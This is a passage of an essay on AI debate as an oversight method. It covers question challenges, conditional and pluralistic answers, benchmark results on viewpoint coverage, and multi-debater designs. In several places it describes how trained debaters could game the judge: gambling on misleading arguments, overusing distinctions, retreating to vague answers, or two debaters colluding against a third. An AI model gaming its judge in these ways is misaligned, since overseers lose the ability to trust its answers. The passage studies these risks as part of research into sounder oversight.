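Letting debaters challenge the question also creates a new risk, because a challenger could replace a difficult question with an easy one that leads the judge to the answer the challenger wants. Barnes and colleagues noticed that debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest side set the framework and the honest side could only attack it. The opponent therefore needs the right to argue that the new question leaves out what the asker cared about.

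Some bad questions have no obvious replacement. Someone who asks whether it is morning or afternoon on the sun may just need to learn how we tell the time. In such cases the challenger could explain why the asker no longer needs an answer. If the asker has to make a decision, as the driver without brakes does, the challenger should have to say how to make it.

The opponent can defeat a challenge by repairing the question. Before the 1870s, a challenger could plausibly have argued that asking whether there are more real numbers than whole numbers makes no sense, because both go on forever and "more" applies only to finite collections. Georg Cantor then proposed that two collections are equally large if we can pair off their members with none left over. He proved that every attempt to pair the whole numbers with the real numbers leaves some real numbers out, so there are more real numbers.

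The challenger could reply that Cantor changed the meaning of "more". That would be useful to debate, since his definition agrees with ordinary usage for finite collections, and the judge can ask whether it preserves what people wanted to know. But the case shows that a reasonable challenge can fail because somebody later finds a good way to make the question precise, so judges should treat an accepted challenge as provisional.

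### The teletransporter debate with a challenge

Suppose Alice answers that the traveller survives teletransportation, and Bob challenges the question. He makes three claims, one for each requirement.

1. The question assumes that there is still something to find out about whether the traveller survives once we know everything that happens to the traveller's body and mind. There isn't.
2. "Survives" means that this further thing reaches Mars, and "dies" means that it doesn't. Both answers depend on the false assumption.
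3. A better question is whether the traveller has as much reason to look forward to life on Mars as someone going to bed has to look forward to the next day.

Alice's best reply starts with the sleeper. If Bob is right about what people are, surviving the night also involves only connections between a body, a brain and a series of experiences. Yet the question of whether someone survived the night isn't empty, because the answer is plainly yes. So "survives" doesn't require the further thing Bob is attacking, and his second claim is false.

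Alice can then argue that the machine preserves the connections that count, namely memory, intention and character. The original matter is missing, but ordinary bodies also replace much of their matter over the years, and Bob hasn't explained why replacing it all at once should be fatal.

Finally, she can use Bob's better question against him. Suppose he is right that the traveller can look forward to Mars as the sleeper looks forward to morning. Then the answer to his new question is yes. Most people who ask whether they will survive want to know whether they can look forward to the future in this way, so this is a reason to answer yes to the old question too.

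This reply defeats the challenge as Bob put it. He showed at most that there are no souls or other further facts, and it doesn't follow that every question about survival is empty. But he could have made a stronger challenge by naming a different defect. In ordinary life the body and the mind continue together, so we have never had to decide which of them "survive" refers to. The machine separates them, so Bob can argue that our use of the word doesn't settle this case, and that the answers "survives" and "dies" both assume that it does.

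He can also answer Alice's last point. If the machine made two people on Mars, each would have all the connections that the single traveller has in the original story, but they can't both be the traveller. Parfit used cases like this to argue that what matters in survival can be present even when the original person isn't, so a reassuring answer to the new question doesn't settle the old one.

Bob should open with this version, since Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if it switches arguments. The debate is then about whether the ordinary meaning of "survive" covers a case in which the mind continues and the body doesn't. Alice might point out that people easily follow stories in which someone wakes up in a different body. Bob might reply that people also follow stories about time travel, and that following a story doesn't commit anyone to a view about what is possible. A debater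 who agreed with Swinburne would challenge Bob at an earlier point and insist that there is a further fact about where the soul is.

A judge could hear all this and remain unsure. Since Bob has the burden of proof, Alice would then win, even if Parfit is right. When challenges are made difficult, correct ones can fail. Alice has earned her reward for answering the challenge, but her win shows only that Bob failed to prove his case, so developers shouldn't use it as a label to teach another model that the traveller survives.

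### Disputation and the kritik

Medieval universities had a more orderly way to deal with ambiguous claims. In a scholastic disputation, a respondent defended a thesis against an opponent. As the form developed, the respondent learned to take the opponent's argument one premise at a time and grant each premise, deny it or draw a distinction. To draw a distinction, the respondent had to give the two senses of the disputed term and say in which sense the premise was true and in which it was false.

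James's squirrel shows how this worked. The opponent argues that whoever passes to the north, east, south and west of an animal goes round it, and that the man does this, so he goes round the squirrel. The respondent grants the first premise if "goes round" means passing through those positions, but denies it if the phrase means passing the animal's front, sides and back. The opponent can then attack the distinction or defend the premise in the sense the respondent denied.

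The respondent has taken a position on each meaning of the question, unlike a debater who merely calls it unclear. The presiding master also had more freedom than the judge of an assigned debate, because he could give his own solution, which might include a distinction neither side had drawn. Francis Bacon complained in *The Advancement of Learning* (1605) that the schoolmen mostly met objections with distinctions instead of refuting them. A debater trained to win might overuse distinctions in the same way, so a judge should ask whether a distinction changes the answer.

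American policy debate goes further with the kritik (German for "critique"). One team, the affirmative, proposes a plan under a set topic, and the other, the negative, argues against it. Since the early 1990s, negative teams have also used kritiks to attack an assumption behind the plan instead of its practical effects. If the affirmative proposes mapping the seabed to find minerals, for example, the negative might argue that this treats nature as merely a store of resources.

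A typical kritik has three parts, which roughly match the three requirements for a challenge. The negative team connects the plan to an assumption, explains what is wrong with the assumption, and offers an alternative way of thinking or acting. The second requirement for a challenge is stricter than its counterpart in a kritik, because a challenger has to show that both of the offered answers depend on the assumption, while the negative team only has to show that the other team's case does.

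People who dislike the kritik complain that teams can use the same one against almost any plan, so they can avoid learning about the year's topic. They also say that the alternative is often vague and may amount to little more than rejecting the plan, that some kritiks rely on difficult philosophical jargon the other team has no time to work out, and that some succeed mainly with judges who already agree with the kritik's politics. Defenders reply that assumptions deserve examination too, and that a team should be able to defend the ones its plan depends on.

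Affirmative teams have a standard defence called the permutation, which argues that the judge could accept both the plan and the alternative, so the kritik is no reason to reject the plan. For example, a team could offer to map the seabed while treating nature with more respect. Alice did something similar when she accepted Bob's new question and argued that its answer supported her own. AI debate could adopt a rule that a challenge fails if the opponent shows that one of the offered answers is still right after the challenger has corrected the assumption.

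## Answers that set out several positions

A debater that challenges a question refuses to answer it as it stands. It could instead accept the question and defend more than one position. Asked whether the traveller survives the teletransporter, it might reply in any of these ways:

- **A conditional answer.** "If surviving means keeping one's memories and character, yes. If it means remaining the same living animal, no." This succeeds if every conditional is true and the list includes every meaning the asker might have had in mind.
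- **A survey of positions.** "Philosophers hold four main views, for these reasons." This succeeds if it includes the reasonable positions, states them accurately and shows how much support each one has.
- **A claim that no position is uniquely right.** "'Survives' and 'dies' are both right." This succeeds only if both answers remain defensible after full reflection.

A survey can be excellent even if only one of its positions is true. A good account of the Richard III dispute, for example, would explain both sides, although only one can be right. The debater should therefore say at the start whether it is describing the positions or endorsing them all, so that it can't defend a survey and later claim to have shown that every position in it is right.

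### Debating one conditional at a time

James gave his fellow campers a conditional answer about the squirrel. A debater that writes its own answer can also make it conditional. An ordinary debate can then follow, because each conditional is a claim that may be true or false.

1. Alice states her conditionals as her opening answer.
2. Bob picks one that he thinks is false, or names an important meaning that she left out.
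3. They debate only that point.
4. If Bob is right, Alice loses. If her answer holds up, she wins.

The last step relies on a rule from Irving and colleagues (2018), which lets a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments. Competitive debaters, by contrast, lose credit for leaving any argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find the rule unnatural, because a judge moved by one of a debater's points may go on believing it after the opponent has shown that another was misleading.

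The judge also has to exclude conditionals that are true for uninteresting reasons. "If the traveller is alive on Mars, the traveller survives" only repeats the question. In the simplest logic of "if", any conditional with a false first part counts as true, including "If France has a king, he is bald". The judge should instead suppose the first part is true and ask whether the second follows.

Suppose Alice gives three conditionals about the teletransporter:

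1. If surviving means that one's memories, intentions and character continue, the traveller survives.
2. If surviving means that the same living animal continues, the traveller dies.
3. If surviving means that the same soul continues, the traveller survives only if the soul goes to Mars.

Bob has a good objection to the conditional about memories and character. Parfit distinguished a narrow view, on which memories and character continue only if they have their normal cause, from wider views that allow other causes. The normal cause is the continued existence of the brain. The machine destroys the brain, so the traveller doesn't survive on the narrow view. Alice should have split the conditional into one for the narrow view and one for the wider views.

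The claim about the animal is harder to attack. Bob might argue that a watch survives being taken apart and reassembled, but the watchmaker reuses the parts, while the machine builds the body on Mars out of new matter. The claim about the soul is nearly impossible to deny, though it leaves open whether there is a soul and where it goes.

Suppose Alice repairs her first conditional, and Parfit, Olson and Swinburne accept the whole list. The traveller still wants to know whether to be afraid of the machine. To answer, Alice has to say which kind of continuation matters, and Parfit and Swinburne disagree about that. She could write another conditional, such as "If memories and character are what matters, the traveller has nothing to fear." But the disputed claim is now in the "if", and the traveller will ask whether it is true, which more conditionals can't settle.

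The method works fully when the asker's purpose determines which meaning applies, as it might in a question about an insurance policy. Otherwise it gives Alice and Bob a clearer question to debate, which may have one right answer or several.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who study how AI models handle disagreement have mainly studied answers that survey several positions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual terms. It defines a correct answer as one that someone can verify conclusively or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with. A reasonable answer is one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or that "significant swaths of the population" would agree with. The Overton window is the set of all reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from political science, where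 it means the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time.

A model can then be pluralistic in three ways:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. Asked to answer as Olson would, it says that the traveller dies because the animal does.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If the population were the philosophers who answered the 2020 survey, it would say "dies" slightly more often than "survives".

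A debater that offers a survey of positions is aiming at Overton pluralism. Steerability would help it state each position fairly. Distributional pluralism is a property of many answers taken together, so a judge can't assess it from a single debate.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a test of Overton pluralism needs two measures. Coverage is the share of the reasonable positions that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of the positions in the answer that are reasonable. Suppose there are four reasonable positions on the teletransporter: survival, death, "it depends on the soul" and "the question is empty". If a debater presents survival, death and an invented view that the traveller survives only if the process is painless, its coverage is two out of four and its validity is two out of three. A debater judged only on coverage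 could score well by listing every view it could find, reasonable or not.

### How much of the disagreement models cover

For the largest of the recent measurements, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people to represent the population of the United States and used 60 questions, ranging from gun control to whether soulmates are real. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three questions and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented it. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used these votes to group people with similar views. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the group holding it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4.

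The models covered 39% of the viewpoints on average, after adjusting for question difficulty. DeepSeek V3 covered the most, at 42%, and Gemma 3-27B the least, at 35%. Even the best answers from all eight models together covered only 69%. On gun control, the participants fell into six groups. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied two of them, which made up about two thirds of the participants, and the other seven models' answers satisfied none.

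When larger groups counted for more, the models scored 48% on average. Answers that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 52%, so the models didn't simply side with the majority.

These scores may make the models look worse than they are. An answer can mention a view without its holders feeling that it represents them, and some questions produced more than 15 groups, which probably included minor variations on the same opinion. The collection also includes "Are there aliens?", which has a right answer even if nobody knows it. The measure counts omissions and doesn't penalise unreasonable views.

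To test newer models from 2025, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the 15 political questions. Grok 4 scored 35%, GPT-5.1 33% and Gemini 3 Pro 19%, so the newer models were not clearly better.

An answer can also look complete because it touches on every topic. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares book reviews written by people with ones written by models. When Gemini 2.5 wrote in the voices of different people, its reviews covered 98% of the topics in the human reviews. All the models did considerably worse at covering what people thought about those topics.

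Training can improve coverage. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for matching a reference list of perspectives, avoiding repetition and following a set format. The reference list came from a collection written by a model and reviewed by people. An untrained model with 3 billion parameters averaged 27.2 on their main test when the prompt asked for several perspectives, while the trained version averaged 46.7 without that request. But the coverage and repetition rewards would not have penalized a new perspective that was distinct but unreasonable. A critic could penalize such perspectives, though this training used neither a critic nor a debate.

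### How a critic could attack a survey

An answer that surveys several positions may be too long for the judge to read in full. Irving and colleagues discuss a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing, a policy in which central banks buy bonds. They would have each debater commit to its whole document at the start and then show the judge only the passages in dispute.

To show an **omission**, the critic names a missing position and shows that it is reasonable and not a variant of one already listed. If an answer on whether a person survives teletransportation lists only survival and death, the critic can point to Parfit's view that the question is empty. This check may matter most when the debater knows what the judge believes. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models covered fewer perspectives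 once a user had revealed a belief.

**Misstatement.** The critic shows that people who hold a position wouldn't recognise the description of it. For example, a quotation from Olson would refute a survey's claim that he thinks the traveller dies because the machine destroys the soul. Models do make similar errors. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from online arguments, reports that models overestimated the number of viewpoints and misclassified concessions. A model that takes "Swinburne's view is appealing, but there are no souls" as support for Swinburne has misclassified a concession.

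An answer that sets out several positions creates **false balance** when it gives them equal standing despite very unequal support. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest stating the support or certainty for each position, though they note that language models struggle to do so. The answer must also specify the kind of support, because many people may believe something for which there is little evidence.

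The critic can prove an omission or a misstatement by discussing a single position. False balance is harder to expose because it depends on how all the positions compare. Irving and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about arguments that combine several kinds of evidence. One debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues doubt that this always works when the parts don't simply add up. They also suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. The same rule would suit a survey, where a debater could include a weak position as long as they labelled it as weak.

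Judges may also mistake an incomplete answer for a balanced one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare seven models with ratings from an earlier study, and people in that study tended to see the models that covered more viewpoints as more politically slanted. The correlation was moderate, and with so few models it could be due to chance. But a bland answer can seem neutral because it leaves out everything controversial, so judges should check what is missing before rewarding a neutral tone.

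### Claiming that no position is uniquely right

A debater that says "survives" and "dies" are both right is making a claim of its own, not just reporting what people think, as a survey does. It should therefore have the burden of proof, as a challenger does. Showing that philosophers have long disagreed doesn't meet that burden, and neither does refuting each side's claim to be the only right answer.

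The debater needs to explain what makes each answer right. It might argue that our use of "survive" doesn't settle the case, and that we could extend the word in two ways, each better than the other for some purposes. Its opponent can defend Swinburne's claim that there is a further fact or Olson's claim that our concept already covers the case, or argue that one extension is better for every purpose. If any of these arguments succeeds, it defeats the claim as the debater stated it. A judge can decide this debate in the ordinary way, because the claim that both answers are right is either true or false.

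### More than two debaters

Irving and colleagues considered using more than two debaters, with a new pair speaking at each step and the judge deciding who won each exchange. A debater in a later exchange then has no reason to defend a lie or mistake from an earlier one. This arrangement differs from giving each position its own debater, which may seem more natural.

They also saw two difficulties. First, the judge has to evaluate statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than judging the whole debate. An amateur can count the score at the end of a game of Go without being able to tell which moves were mistakes. Second, games with more than two players are harder to solve, and the most impressive results from training programs against themselves had come from two-player zero-sum games.

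Assigning one debater to each position would add other problems. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol compete for one point, and Alice and Bob agree to attack only Carol. Alice and Bob can then each expect half a point instead of a third, although the rewards still add up to one. The zero-sum rule prevents this kind of cooperation only when there are two players. Three assigned positions also still force a choice if the judge has to name one winner.

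Elasky and colleagues distinguish debate before a judge from methods, also called "debate", in which several models discuss a question and then vote. A majority vote wouldn't solve the problem, because adding more copies of a model that favours the answer "dies" could change the result without adding an argument. Two debaters seem enough for most purposes, with one presenting several positions and the other looking for faults.

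Some of these designs exist, and others only combine published ideas.

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| Measuring how many viewpoints a model's answer covers | Tried by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with human ratings |
| Training a model to cover more viewpoints | Tried by Fu and colleagues, without a debate or critic |
| A new pair of debaters at each step | Proposed by Irving and colleagues |
| A conditional answer whose opponent attacks one conditional | A construction from the 2018 rules and James's method |
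| A survey whose critic looks for omission, misstatement and false balance | A construction from the 2018 rules and the measures of pluralism |

### Vagueness, settled questions and decisions

If judges reward answers that set out several positions, debaters may learn to say only that a matter is complicated. But under the standards above, a good answer with several positions is easier to attack than a plain "yes". If each of Alice's three conditionals has an independent 90% chance of withstanding Bob's best attack, all three withstand it only 73% of the time. Since one flaw is enough to lose, Alice may prefer a simpler, less accurate answer.

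A graded verdict would reduce this pressure. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge give one debater any score from −1 to 1 and the other the opposite score, because a debater that only has to win may gamble on misleading arguments when it is behind. The judge could then penalize Alice slightly for a small error in a good survey and heavily for saying nothing definite.

A survey may also present a settled matter as open. Thousands of people have believed that switching doors in vos Savant's game makes no difference, and by Sorensen and colleagues' definition, that belief might count as reasonable because so many people share it. The critic should therefore be able to win by proving that one answer is correct. In this game, staying with the first door wins only if the first guess was right, which happens a third of the time, so switching wins the other two thirds. Where no such proof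 exists, the judge has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to settle the question, and people will disagree about that too.

A debater can set out several positions and still recommend one action. This answers the remaining objection, that people often have to act, as the traveller must either enter the machine or not. Sometimes the positions support the same action. If an ordinary rocket also goes to Mars, the traveller should take it, because they would survive that journey on all three of Alice's meanings. If the Earth is about to become uninhabitable and the machine is the only way off it, the traveller should use the machine, because staying means death on any view that ties survival to the body or the mind.

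It is harder to advise a traveller who could take the rocket but would save eight months by using the machine. The debater has to say how much weight it gives to the possibility that the machine kills people, and recommend one or the other on that basis. Its opponent can dispute that weight or argue for the other choice.
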